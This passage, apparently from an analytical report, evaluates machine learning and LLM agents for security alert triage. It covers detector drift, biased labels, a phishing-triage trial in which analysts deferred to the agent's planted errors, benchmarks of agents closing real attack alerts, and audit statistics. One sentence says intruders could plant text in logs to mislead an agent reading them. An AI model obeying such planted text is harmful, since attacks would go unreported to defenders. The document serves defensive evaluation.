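A detector can also fail on data from the same period as its training data if someone else collected it. Arp and colleagues trained a detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese markets. The address play.google.com was among its five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Chow and colleagues took harmless apps from one group of markets and malware from another, and five detectors scored an F1 between 0.81 and 0.94. When they swapped the two sources in the test set, the same detectors scored between 0.06 and 0.08.

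In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a less contrived test with six public datasets of Windows programs, all described by the same 2,381 features. They trained one set of models on two of the datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, and a second set on those two plus ERMDS, whose malware has been obfuscated (rewritten or packed to disguise its contents). They reduced the features to between 128 and 384, used four kinds of decision-tree model, and tested them on held-out files from the training datasets and on datasets not used in training. The table gives recall for the kind of model that did best on the held-out files.

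| Test data | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS: recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | With ERMDS added: recall at 1% false positives | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out files from the training datasets | 97.5% | 91.3% | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| TRITIUM, threats found in 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 77.5% |
| INFERNO, attack tools used by security testers | 86.5% | 81.9% | 86.2% | 45.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 35.5% | 14.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
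| ERMDS | 9.4% | 3.0% | Used in training | Used in training |

The age of the files does not explain this pattern. The models did well on TRITIUM, which is newer than EMBER and BODMAS, but badly on SOREL-20M, whose files come from roughly the same years as those two datasets. Some of the gap may come from differences in how each team prepared its data. If so, a detector could lose accuracy for the same reason when an organisation feeds it data from its own systems. Adding obfuscated files to the training data did not make the model more robust in general, and it cut recall on SOREL-20M from 35.5% to 6%.

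F1, the usual summary score, would have hidden the worst failure. The first model's F1 on ERMDS was still 84%, although the model scored a malicious file higher than a harmless one only 55% of the time. The recall figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they depend on resetting the threshold for each dataset to reach the stated false positive rate. Doing that on a live network requires plenty of correctly labelled local data.

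### Where the labels come from

A test compares a detector's verdicts with ground truth, the labels the testers take as correct. Vitale, Caballero and colleagues point out that studies reporting almost perfect malware detection build their ground truth in different ways, and even define a malware family differently.

Labels for files usually come from antivirus votes. Pendlebury and colleagues treated an app as harmless if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on. Engines disagree about those apps, so a test without them is probably easier than real use. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain items from test data. The choice of threshold can also change results considerably. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt one dataset with a threshold of two votes instead of fifteen,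 the average F1 of their strongest detector over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. On their other dataset, changing the threshold made no clear difference.

Labels for alerts often come from analysts' past decisions. The analysts Moosmann and colleagues studied were right 83% of the time, so a model trained on similarly accurate decisions would learn from labels that were wrong about one time in six. Staged attacks give more reliable labels, because whoever ran the attack knows which records belong to it. But staged attacks are often too easy to detect, as in the Kitsune test, or too narrow, as in the recording used to test AIDA, where two rules raised nearly all the attack alerts.

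Antivirus votes and analysts' decisions share a deeper problem: an attack nobody found is labeled as harmless in the data. Suppose a network suffered 100 attacks and the existing system found 70. The other 30 are labeled as normal activity. One new model finds the same 70 attacks, and another finds 65 of them plus 25 of the other 30.

| | Copies the old system | Finds new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
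| True recall | 70% | 90% |
| Recall according to the labels | 100% | 93% |
| Real attacks counted as false alarms | 0 | 25 |

A team that trusted the labels would pick the worse model. Training on those labels causes the same problem, because the algorithm counts every flag on one of the 30 missed attacks as an error and adjusts the model to avoid it. The new model therefore learns to miss the kinds of attack the old system missed, even if no attacker has corrupted the labels.

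The supercomputing centre's monitoring tool missed four of the 11 attacks that Yang and colleagues checked, so mislabelled attacks are probably common. To find them, a team needs evidence that does not depend on the old detector, such as user reports or a manual review of events that raised no alert.

### What large vendors can avoid

Security vendors can fairly object that most of these studies test academic models trained once on public data. A company with software on millions of machines receives new files every day and has no reason to leave a detector unchanged for five years. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual remedy for drift, active learning, in which experts periodically label selected new samples and developers retrain the model on them. A classifier in *AsmRAG* lost four points of F1 over roughly 18 months, and one that its vendor retrains every month should lose far less. Data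 from so many machines also reduces sampling bias, particularly for files, because a program that is malicious at one customer is usually malicious at all the others.

Retraining depends on accurate labels, though, and the newest labels are the least reliable. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A vendor can wait for better labels while the model gets older, or train now on verdicts that may change. Its own analysts can label some files sooner, but they can examine only a small share. An extended version of the Android work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

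Raff and Kapoor, who work for the security company CrowdStrike, say that every company in the industry has only a partial view of malware. They know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any online scanning service. A new campaign also starts with only a handful of samples, even if the vendor holds many older ones. Malware developers can also get ahead of the retraining. According to *Trident*, they often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep changing the code until no engine detects it.

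A vendor's data helps least in determining what is normal for one organisation. The university's SOC would not have learned from millions of other customers' files that its own students often set up tunnels. A vendor that learns from its customers' alerts also has the problem of missed attacks on a larger scale, because many of those alerts came from its own product. If the product missed an attack at every customer, all of them will have recorded it as normal activity.

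## What trials have measured when machine learning helps analysts

Error rates describe a detector on its own, but in a SOC, analysts read its output and may correct its mistakes, repeat them or lose time over them. The most direct way to measure how a tool affects analysts' work is a randomised trial, in which analysts are randomly assigned to work with or without it.

Microsoft, which sells such tools, has run several trials. An early one tested Security Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, with 149 novices. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that novices who had the assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. A later trial had professionals use an agent, and included cases in which the agent was wrong.

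### A randomised trial of phishing triage

Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and an analyst then decides whether each one is an attack. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent built for this job. Bono, who works for Microsoft, assigned 167 professional analysts from outside the company to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails.

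The 52 analysts in the control group got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and the emails it had classified as malicious came first. The remaining 59 got emails sorted the same way but saw no verdicts, and did not know that software had done the sorting. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising an attack earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless email.

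The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for analysts to catch by reversing some verdicts and substituting explanations from similar emails. Each queue contained one attack marked harmless, one harmless email marked malicious, and 23 emails with correct verdicts. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large random samples.

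In normal use, the agent closes the mail it judges harmless and analysts read only the rest. The participants read all the mail, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had read only the flagged mail. The table compares the rate at which they would have found attacks, per minute, with the control group's rate.

| Share of mail that is malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, relative to controls |
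|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The paper's headline figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent never errs. Its 11 correct verdicts on malicious emails are weak evidence for that, because an agent that catches only 76% of attacks would get all 11 right about one time in 20. For mail like Microsoft's, 5.0 is the better estimate, given the company's internal measurements. Between 78% and 87% of the gain came from analysts not reading the mail the agent had cleared, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

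Bono also reports a 77% improvement in F1, from 0.53 to 0.93. Much of this follows from the same assumption. If the agent is always right and analysts read only what it flags, they never see a harmless email, so they cannot raise a false alarm. With the agent at 80%, F1 is 0.77, still well above the control group's.

### The cost in missed attacks

The trial's figures do not establish Bono's conclusion that the gains in productivity "imply no protection costs". An agent with 80% recall passes that share of attacks to analysts, who confirmed 88% of the attacks they received, so together they find 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Part of that gap arises because the least experienced analysts had the highest recall and the group with the agent had the fewest of them. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

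One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within 3 points of the manual level, and the measured loss was 4 points. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but in a trial this size the true loss could also be much larger. The published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. To show that protection does not suffer, a trial would need enough analysts and attacks to rule out a loss greater than 3 points.

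### Deferring to the agent's verdict

Because participants read the whole queue, the trial also measured how the agent's verdicts affected their own.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Error rate of analysts who saw the verdict | Error rate of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |

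Analysts who saw an agent's false "harmless" verdict on an attack missed it 46% of the time, against 17% for controls. They also raised far fewer false alarms on mail the agent had correctly cleared. In each queue, deferring to the agent helped them on 19 emails and hurt them on one, which was an attack.

Bono found no similar deference to "malicious" verdicts. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time than controls on malicious emails, which suggests that they were investigating for themselves. Some of that extra time probably comes from the order of the queue, because analysts with the agent saw the flagged emails first, while they were still learning the task, whereas controls saw them at any point.

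The 46% might not apply to real errors, because the agent had detected every one of these attacks before Bono reversed its verdicts. Attack emails that the agent misses are probably harder for people too, so analysts working without it might also miss more than 17% of them.

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on an AI system, unless checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they saw the system's recommendation reduced over-reliance. An explanation of why an email is harmless is not easy to check, because the analyst has to look for signs of an attack that the explanation leaves out.

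Practitioners also worry about over-reliance. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations' SOCs, who rated it the highest of five risks of language models, ahead of invented facts and data leaks. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output, and blamed time pressure, fatigue and habit. One manager described how staff skip a review once because the tool has been working well, then keep skipping it until the model is in effect making the decisions. Bono's participants spent about an hour on the task, which was too short for such habits to form.

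Bono treats analysts' deference as a reason to let the agent close mail by itself, since they would mostly agree with it anyway. But analysts who read everything still caught 54% of the planted misses, enough to raise the team's recall from 70% to about 81%. If 12% of mail is malicious and the agent catches 80% of attacks, about one cleared email in 37 is an attack. Analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on a harmless email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but the totals only work in minutes), so each extra attack would take about two hours to find. A team without that much time could read a random sample of the cleared mail, preferably with the agent's verdicts hidden.

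### Agents that triage alone

No analyst looks again at mail or alerts that an agent closes by itself, so everything depends on how often the agent is right. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, the test behind AIDA's results, to measure this. An agent starts with one alert and has to search the recorded activity for evidence before closing or escalating it. They ran five common designs on the 1,247 alerts, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Their figures imply these totals:

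| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Takes a majority vote of three investigations | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

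The simplest design did best, and Chain-of-Verification did worst even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert. A common mistake was treating an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct closed 69 of 70 attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 47 of 155 when at least one did. A search can come back empty because it covers the wrong period or looks for a detail that appears only once, and in those cases the empty result doesn't help determine whether the alert is real.

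The habit of closing alerts after finding no records is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts this way, and 937 of those decisions (82%) were correct. Since 82% of all alerts in the sample were harmless, an alert closed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

Asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Most of Self-Refine's reversals came without new evidence. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one.

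AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1%. It records a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence, and it made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Its most distinctive features, the challenge and the separate judge, seem to have contributed little to catching attacks. The judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them the first agent's proposals to escalate harmless alerts. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the processing. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the first agent alone.

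*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found the same weakness in a different test. A language model reviewed 114 alerts from a day and a half of activity and closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 33 a day to about three. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it read included an attack, which left 12 to 17 attacks with no alert in the analysts' queue. If each check takes ten minutes, the model saved about five hours a day but hid eight to eleven attacks a day. Any team that could find those five hours would do better to check the alerts itself.

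### A baseline of two rules

Two web-server rules would have outperformed AIDA, which makes its result look less impressive. The evidence was one-sided, as the full list of rules that raised the alerts shows.

| What the rule detects | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
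| Successful login to a mailbox | 0 | 433 |
| Generic event from the network monitor | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts (187 and 33) and no harmless ones. Escalating only their alerts gives an F1 of 0.989, compared with 0.958 for AIDA, which also costs about 11 cents and takes about 13 seconds per alert.

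Nobody could have known in advance to choose those two rules, and the choice would fail on most real networks. The intruder's scanning tools caused the errors by requesting many pages from the web server. On a public website, broken links and search engines cause such errors all day, but in this recording no harmless visitor caused an alert. An agent could therefore score well by learning to distrust web-server errors, so a high score would not show that it had investigated carefully. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

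The other five attack alerts give a better idea of how an agent handles less one-sided evidence. AIDA caught one of the two from the intruder's use of administrator rights and none of the three from a scan of the network's services. Five alerts are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are the only attack alerts in the sample that the two rules leave unsolved.

AIDA's results on a second recording, with different attacks and a lower share of attack alerts, are more encouraging. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. Tsegai and colleagues report no results for the five common designs on this recording, so it is hard to say how difficult the alerts were. Those designs' failures on the first recording are still informative, because two fixed rules can nearly solve it and it should have been easy. An intruder who knew that an agent was reading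 the logs could plant text in them to mislead it, and neither recording tests this.

### Evidence from working SOCs

Studies of live operations use real alerts, but they can rarely show whether a verdict was correct. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, and measured how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group after the adopters first used the tool. By the third month, adopters had cut their time by about 30% relative to the others, or roughly 17 minutes per incident. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months and only just significant in the third.

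*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to study how often teams reopened closed incidents. Its main estimate is a 68% reduction after adoption. That estimate fell to 19% when the data included organisations with extremely high reopening rates, and none of the paper's four alternative calculations gave a statistically significant result.

Both papers acknowledge that adopters may have improved for other reasons. A company whose security budget has grown might buy Copilot and also hire more analysts. The studies' measures can also miss mistakes. If an analyst reads a confident summary and wrongly closes a real attack, the incident counts as resolved quickly, and nobody reopens it unless someone notices the error. Analysts could therefore resolve incidents faster and reopen fewer of them while missing more attacks, and Bono's trial gives some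 reason to worry about this.

CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, studied how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4 over ten months. Of the more than 3,000 questions they asked, only 4% sought a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, and 22% sought help with writing. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports that about 31% asked for an explanation of a command. CSIRO concludes that the analysts kept the decisions for themselves, but it does not report whether GPT-4's answers were right or led to better decisions. These analysts also got a verdict only if they asked for one, whereas a triage agent supplies one with every alert.

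The people whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 described similar uses. The researchers recorded whether each person was describing something they had experienced or only imagined. Several SOCs already used language models to write reports, summarise threat news or train new staff. Most interviewees thought current models could not analyse incidents, and many blamed the models' lack of information about the organisation. At one company, a model kept reporting the nightly backups as data theft. Almost everyone suggested giving models access to the organisation's own documents, but only one person had done it.

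Interviewees wanted people to check the output, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts worked with the model, they spent less effort and produced more readable and consistent summaries.

A tool that does not fit the work may also go unused. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026), two researchers spent six months inside a multinational company's SOC, building tools with its analysts. One tool wrote database searches. Its first version relied mainly on examples from the vendor's website, could not read the alert under investigation, and filled in generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the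 researchers added a box for pasting in logs and collected examples from the analysts' own investigations. The study shows how the tool came into regular use, but it did not test whether investigations became more accurate.

### Uses whose output can be checked

A false "harmless" verdict is hard to catch because checking it means repeating the investigation. Some other security tasks produce results that people or programs can test directly, and the evidence that machine learning helps is stronger for those tasks.

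One is finding flaws in software. A model reports a suspected flaw, and a reviewer tries to reproduce it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could search their own software, and the company has used the model itself to scan open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its own findings. These were the totals on 2 November:

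| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

With 94% of reviewed reports confirmed, reviewers waste little time on false ones. However, Anthropic pays for the reviews and prioritizes serious flaws, and the firms have examined only 17% of the suspected flaws, so the remaining reports may be less reliable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

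The model is less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In an earlier count, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical. Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but judging its severity also requires knowing how people use the software and what an attacker could gain.

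Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to assess its claims. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Anthropic temporarily withholds details to keep attackers from exploiting flaws before a patch is available, and it has since published hundreds of advisory records that outsiders can examine. The low number of patches also partly reflects a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and 3,225 of the reports arrived without outside review, leaving maintainers to check them.

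Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, because no complete list of them exists. A missed flaw makes the software no less secure than before, as long as nobody treats a clean scan as proof of safety. Missing an attack during alert triage does more harm, because the agent closes the alert that might have exposed it.

Formal verification is a stricter check. A programmer writes a mathematical statement about what a program can or cannot do, then writes a proof of it. A separate program, called a proof checker, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again, so the model's mistakes use computing time but do not weaken security.

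A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. For example, a program proven free of memory errors on inputs up to a set size could still crash on a larger input or fail in some other way.

Proof checkers can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, a widely used checker. Two of Lean's ways of running a calculation gave contradictory answers, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory error within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

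A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into writing and reviewing statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds. For a complete cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to read a thousand lines of them. Succinct's engineers still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

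## How to decide whether a proposed use is worth deploying

Suppose a vendor offers a security team an agent that closes low-severity alerts without an analyst seeing them. The team receives 10,000 of these alerts a quarter, and its analysts open every one, at about ten minutes each. The agent would close 8,000 and pass on the rest, saving about 1,330 hours. A wrongly closed alert does not fail a check the way an invalid proof does, so the team needs another way to find out whether the agent is closing real attacks. It could work through these steps:

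1. Name the decision the agent would make, and measure how well the team makes it today.
2. Estimate how many of the alerts are real and what each kind of mistake costs.
3. Ask who writes the input, whether mistakes come to light, whether anyone can undo them, and whether a simple rule does as well.
4. Write down what would make the team stop.
5. Run the agent silently beside the existing process, and test it with audits and planted attacks.
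6. Widen its authority in stages.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

Without this evaluation, the team would struggle to judge the agent by switching it on and counting incidents. A prevented attack leaves no record of the damage it would have done, and a missed one may be discovered months later or never. Incident counts also vary by chance. A team that averages four serious incidents a year will have two or fewer in about one year in four, even if its defences have not changed.

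Attackers also adapt. An intruder who learns that nobody reads low-severity alerts can stick to activity that triggers only those. The unread alerts would then contain more attacks than the team's past records suggest.

### The decision, the baseline and the costs

The decision is whether to close an alert without an analyst reading it. A vendor may describe the benefit in vague terms such as "50% faster investigations", which Chuvakin told Help Net Security could mean almost anything. He wants claims a buyer can hold the vendor to, such as an average of seven minutes to reach a verdict on hijacked accounts in Amazon's cloud.

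The baseline for a proposed use is how well analysts perform now, not perfection. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate incidents, experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. A team can measure its own rates by giving its analysts old alerts whose outcomes it already knows.

Suppose its records show that about ten of the 10,000 alerts each quarter, or 0.1%, were real. At the costs used earlier, $20 for a needless check and $50,000 for a missed attack, an alert is worth opening if the chance that it is real is at least 0.04%, so the analysts' present work pays for itself. Closing 8,000 alerts would save $160,000, enough to cover about three missed attacks. The agent therefore has to send the analysts at least seven of the ten real alerts.

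If only one alert in 10,000 were real, closing them all unread would cost less than opening them. The team would then have to compare the agent with that policy instead of with its analysts.

### How the agent could fail

Intruders write part of what the agent reads, because the file names, web addresses and account names they choose end up in alerts. Detection rules already have this weakness. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, an intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the rule exceptions that depend on a file's location just by choosing a file name. An agent that reads such details needs adversarial testing as well as the tests described below.

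An analyst who opens an alert that the agent wrongly escalated sees the mistake that day, but nobody sees the mistake when the agent wrongly closes one. The team can reopen a closed alert if it keeps the records, but it cannot recover the time an intruder has gained.

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how the security company Sophos uses the triage classifier mentioned earlier, which learns from analysts' decisions and closes some alerts before anyone sees them. In all but two of its known misses, the same events had also raised other alerts, which the classifier passed on to analysts. This suggests that wrongly closing one alert is often less harmful than missing an attack, though an intruder who raises only one low-severity alert could go unnoticed if the classifier closed it.

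A simple rule may do as well as a model. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that ranked 47,064 groups of alerts. Analysts who could review about a quarter of the groups would have seen 6% of those containing attacks by following the model, 42% by ranking groups by their number of alerts, and about 25% by picking at random.

On public data, the Sophos classifier slightly outperformed a simple rule that scored each alert by how often alerts of that type had been malicious. When both closed the same share of alerts, the rule missed 12.4% of the attack alerts and the classifier missed 9.0%. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that the public data were unusually easy, and the classifier also outperformed a similar rule on the company's own alerts. A buyer should ask for this comparison on its own alerts, because a rule costs less to run and is easier to inspect.

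### Running silently

In a silent run, the agent records a verdict on every alert but closes none of them, and analysts work as usual without seeing its verdicts. Someone else should then review the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the agent.

The run has to use new alerts. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) rewrote an agent's instructions until it caught every alert that analysts had escalated among 100 past alerts from each of four detection scenarios at a large company. On 150 later alerts from each scenario, the agent still caught every escalated alert in three scenarios but only 81% in the fourth. One of the three perfect scores rests on only five escalated alerts. In the phishing scenario, the agent achieved perfect recall but closed only about a third of the harmless alerts.

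The length of the run should depend on how many attacks it includes, not on how many alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for an agent tested on six alerts. The published rates imply that four of them were attacks, and an agent that missed half of all attacks would still catch all four about one time in 16.

Silent running cannot reveal an attack that both the agent and the analysts dismiss, so some of the cases the agent closes need a second, more careful review.

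### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose the team picks 300 of the 8,000 alerts the agent would have closed, investigates them thoroughly and finds no attack. If a share p of all the closed alerts are attacks, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

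The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 audited alerts, the limit is 1%, so up to about 80 of the 8,000 closed alerts could have been attacks.

| Closed alerts audited, no attack found | Upper limit on the share that are attacks | Attacks there could be among 8,000 | Audit time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 240 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 80 | 50 hours |
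| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 | 500 hours |

The true number is probably far below 80, because the team records only ten real attacks a quarter. But that count includes only attacks somebody noticed. If the 300 alerts included one attack, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 126 attacks.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, where a company has to estimate the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the side effect. The same question applies to auditors, because if they recognise only 85% of the attacks they examine, the limit for 300 alerts rises from 80 attacks to about 94.

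Random audits take a lot of time when attacks are rare. Getting the limit down to 0.04%, the break-even point in this example, takes 7,500 clean audits. That is 1,250 hours of work, nearly all the time the agent saves in a quarter. Even spread over a year, the audits would cover almost one in four closures. A smaller audit would probably miss the problem. If three of the 8,000 closed alerts were attacks, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 89% of the time.

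The audit can be much smaller if other alerts usually expose the same attack. If they did so nine times out of ten, a wrongly closed alert would cost $5,000 on average, the break-even share would be 0.4%, and it would be enough to audit 750 closed alerts and find none wrongly closed.

Planting attacks tests the agent with fewer alerts than random sampling, because nearly all randomly chosen alerts are harmless and so don't test whether it catches attacks. Testers carry out harmless versions of known intrusions that raise low-severity alerts, with no marking the agent could recognise. If the agent escalates all 60 planted alerts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of such attacks it misses. With ten real attacks a quarter, it would miss at most one every two quarters on average, well within what the savings can cover.

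The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones. The team still needs some random audits, because they can find attacks the testers did not think of.

### Widening authority, and when to stop

After a good silent run, the agent could recommend closures for analysts to approve. The team could then let it close one type of alert by itself, such as successful mailbox logins, and add other types as the agent builds a record on each. The agent's access permissions should enforce these limits, since a written instruction may fail. In the later Strike48 survey, which Infosecurity Magazine reported, 46% of security leaders made technical enforcement a condition for trusting an agent to act alone, and 57% wanted proof of accuracy in their own environment.

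Many teams are still at the approval stage. In the Prophet Security survey cited in Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), 57% of respondents required a person to review every AI decision before closing an alert, and 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself. Approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because analysts in Bono's trial tended to defer to a "harmless" verdict. The team should keep giving analysts some alerts with the verdict hidden.

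Once an agent closes alerts by itself, the team has to keep checking what it closes. The Sophos classifier closed 61% of about 3.1 million live alerts over six months. The company sends analysts a sample of the alerts the classifier would have closed, drawn equally from every type so that rare ones get checked. It also leaves the classifier's closures out of the training data so that the model does not learn from its own mistakes. Turcotte and colleagues estimate from the sample that the classifier missed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation, or less than one a week for each customer. They measured this against analysts' decisions, so an attack that analysts also dismissed does not count as a miss.

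The team should write its stopping rule before the trial, while nobody has a result to defend. Under the strict rule in Chen and colleagues' design, analysts check a sample of closed alerts, and a single missed threat sends the agent back for revision. If no revised version catches every recent threat, people take over all the alerts again. For the proposed agent, the team might pause closures for any alert type in which an audit finds a missed attack, and withdraw the agent's authority altogether if it misses more than three of 60 planted attacks.

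The agent should also go back to silent running when its underlying model changes, because a vendor's model update may in effect produce a different agent. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on the same 300 alerts, and recall ranged from 9% to 100%.

Each permission to close a type of alert should have an end date. Exceptions in detection rules usually have none, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* found that 87% were still in force after three years. Maintainers added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them.

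The trial also needs an end date. Chuvakin and Rochford describe "pilot purgatory", in which a tool keeps writing summaries while analysts still make every decision and the tool's role never grows. By a set date, the team should either give the tool more authority or stop paying for it.

### Reading a vendor's figures

In 2026 Stellar Cyber, which sells a triage agent, published results from 124 days of customer trials. The best-known result is that the agent and the analysts agreed 99.7% of the time. A buyer would need to know what the 99.7% is a percentage of, and whether the analysts had seen the agent's verdict before giving their own.

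Stellar Cyber announced that its agent had analysed 138,475 alerts and closed 64% of them as false positives, which would be about 88,600 closures. A heading in the same announcement instead describes the figure as 64% of false positives. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports 8,047 closures and describes the 64% as a share of the agent's verdicts. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or one for every 11 alerts. A verdict may have covered a group of alerts, or the agent may have judged only some of them.

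If the 99.7% refers to those 12,600 verdicts, the agent and the analysts disagreed on about 38. If the analysts judged every closure independently, then even if all 38 were attacks that the agent had closed, it would have missed only about 2% of the real attacks, which is an excellent result. But the announcement describes the agent as clearing noise before it reached a person, so analysts may never have read many of the closed alerts. If they did read them but saw the agent's verdict first, some of their agreement was probably deference.

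High accuracy is also easy to achieve when nearly every alert is harmless. In Chuvakin and Rochford's report, a practitioner tested a language model on 348 known false positives and one planted attack. The model got 71% right and missed the attack. A program that called all 349 alerts harmless would have scored 99.7%. This effect cannot explain Stellar Cyber's result if analysts confirmed its 1,875 escalations, because a program that closed every alert would then have agreed with them only about 85% of the time.

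Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate", which could mean two things. If 99.93% of the alerts it closes are harmless, about six of every 8,000 closed alerts are attacks, twice as many as the savings would cover in the example. If it closes 99.93% of all harmless alerts, the figure doesn't show how many attacks it also closes.

A drop in alerts is no better as evidence. Merlin Gillespie of the security company Cybanetix warns in the same report that the tool may be suppressing real signals. A buyer can instead ask how many attacks the trial included, how many of them the agent closed, who determined the right answer, and whether that person had seen the agent's verdict.

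### When waiting costs more

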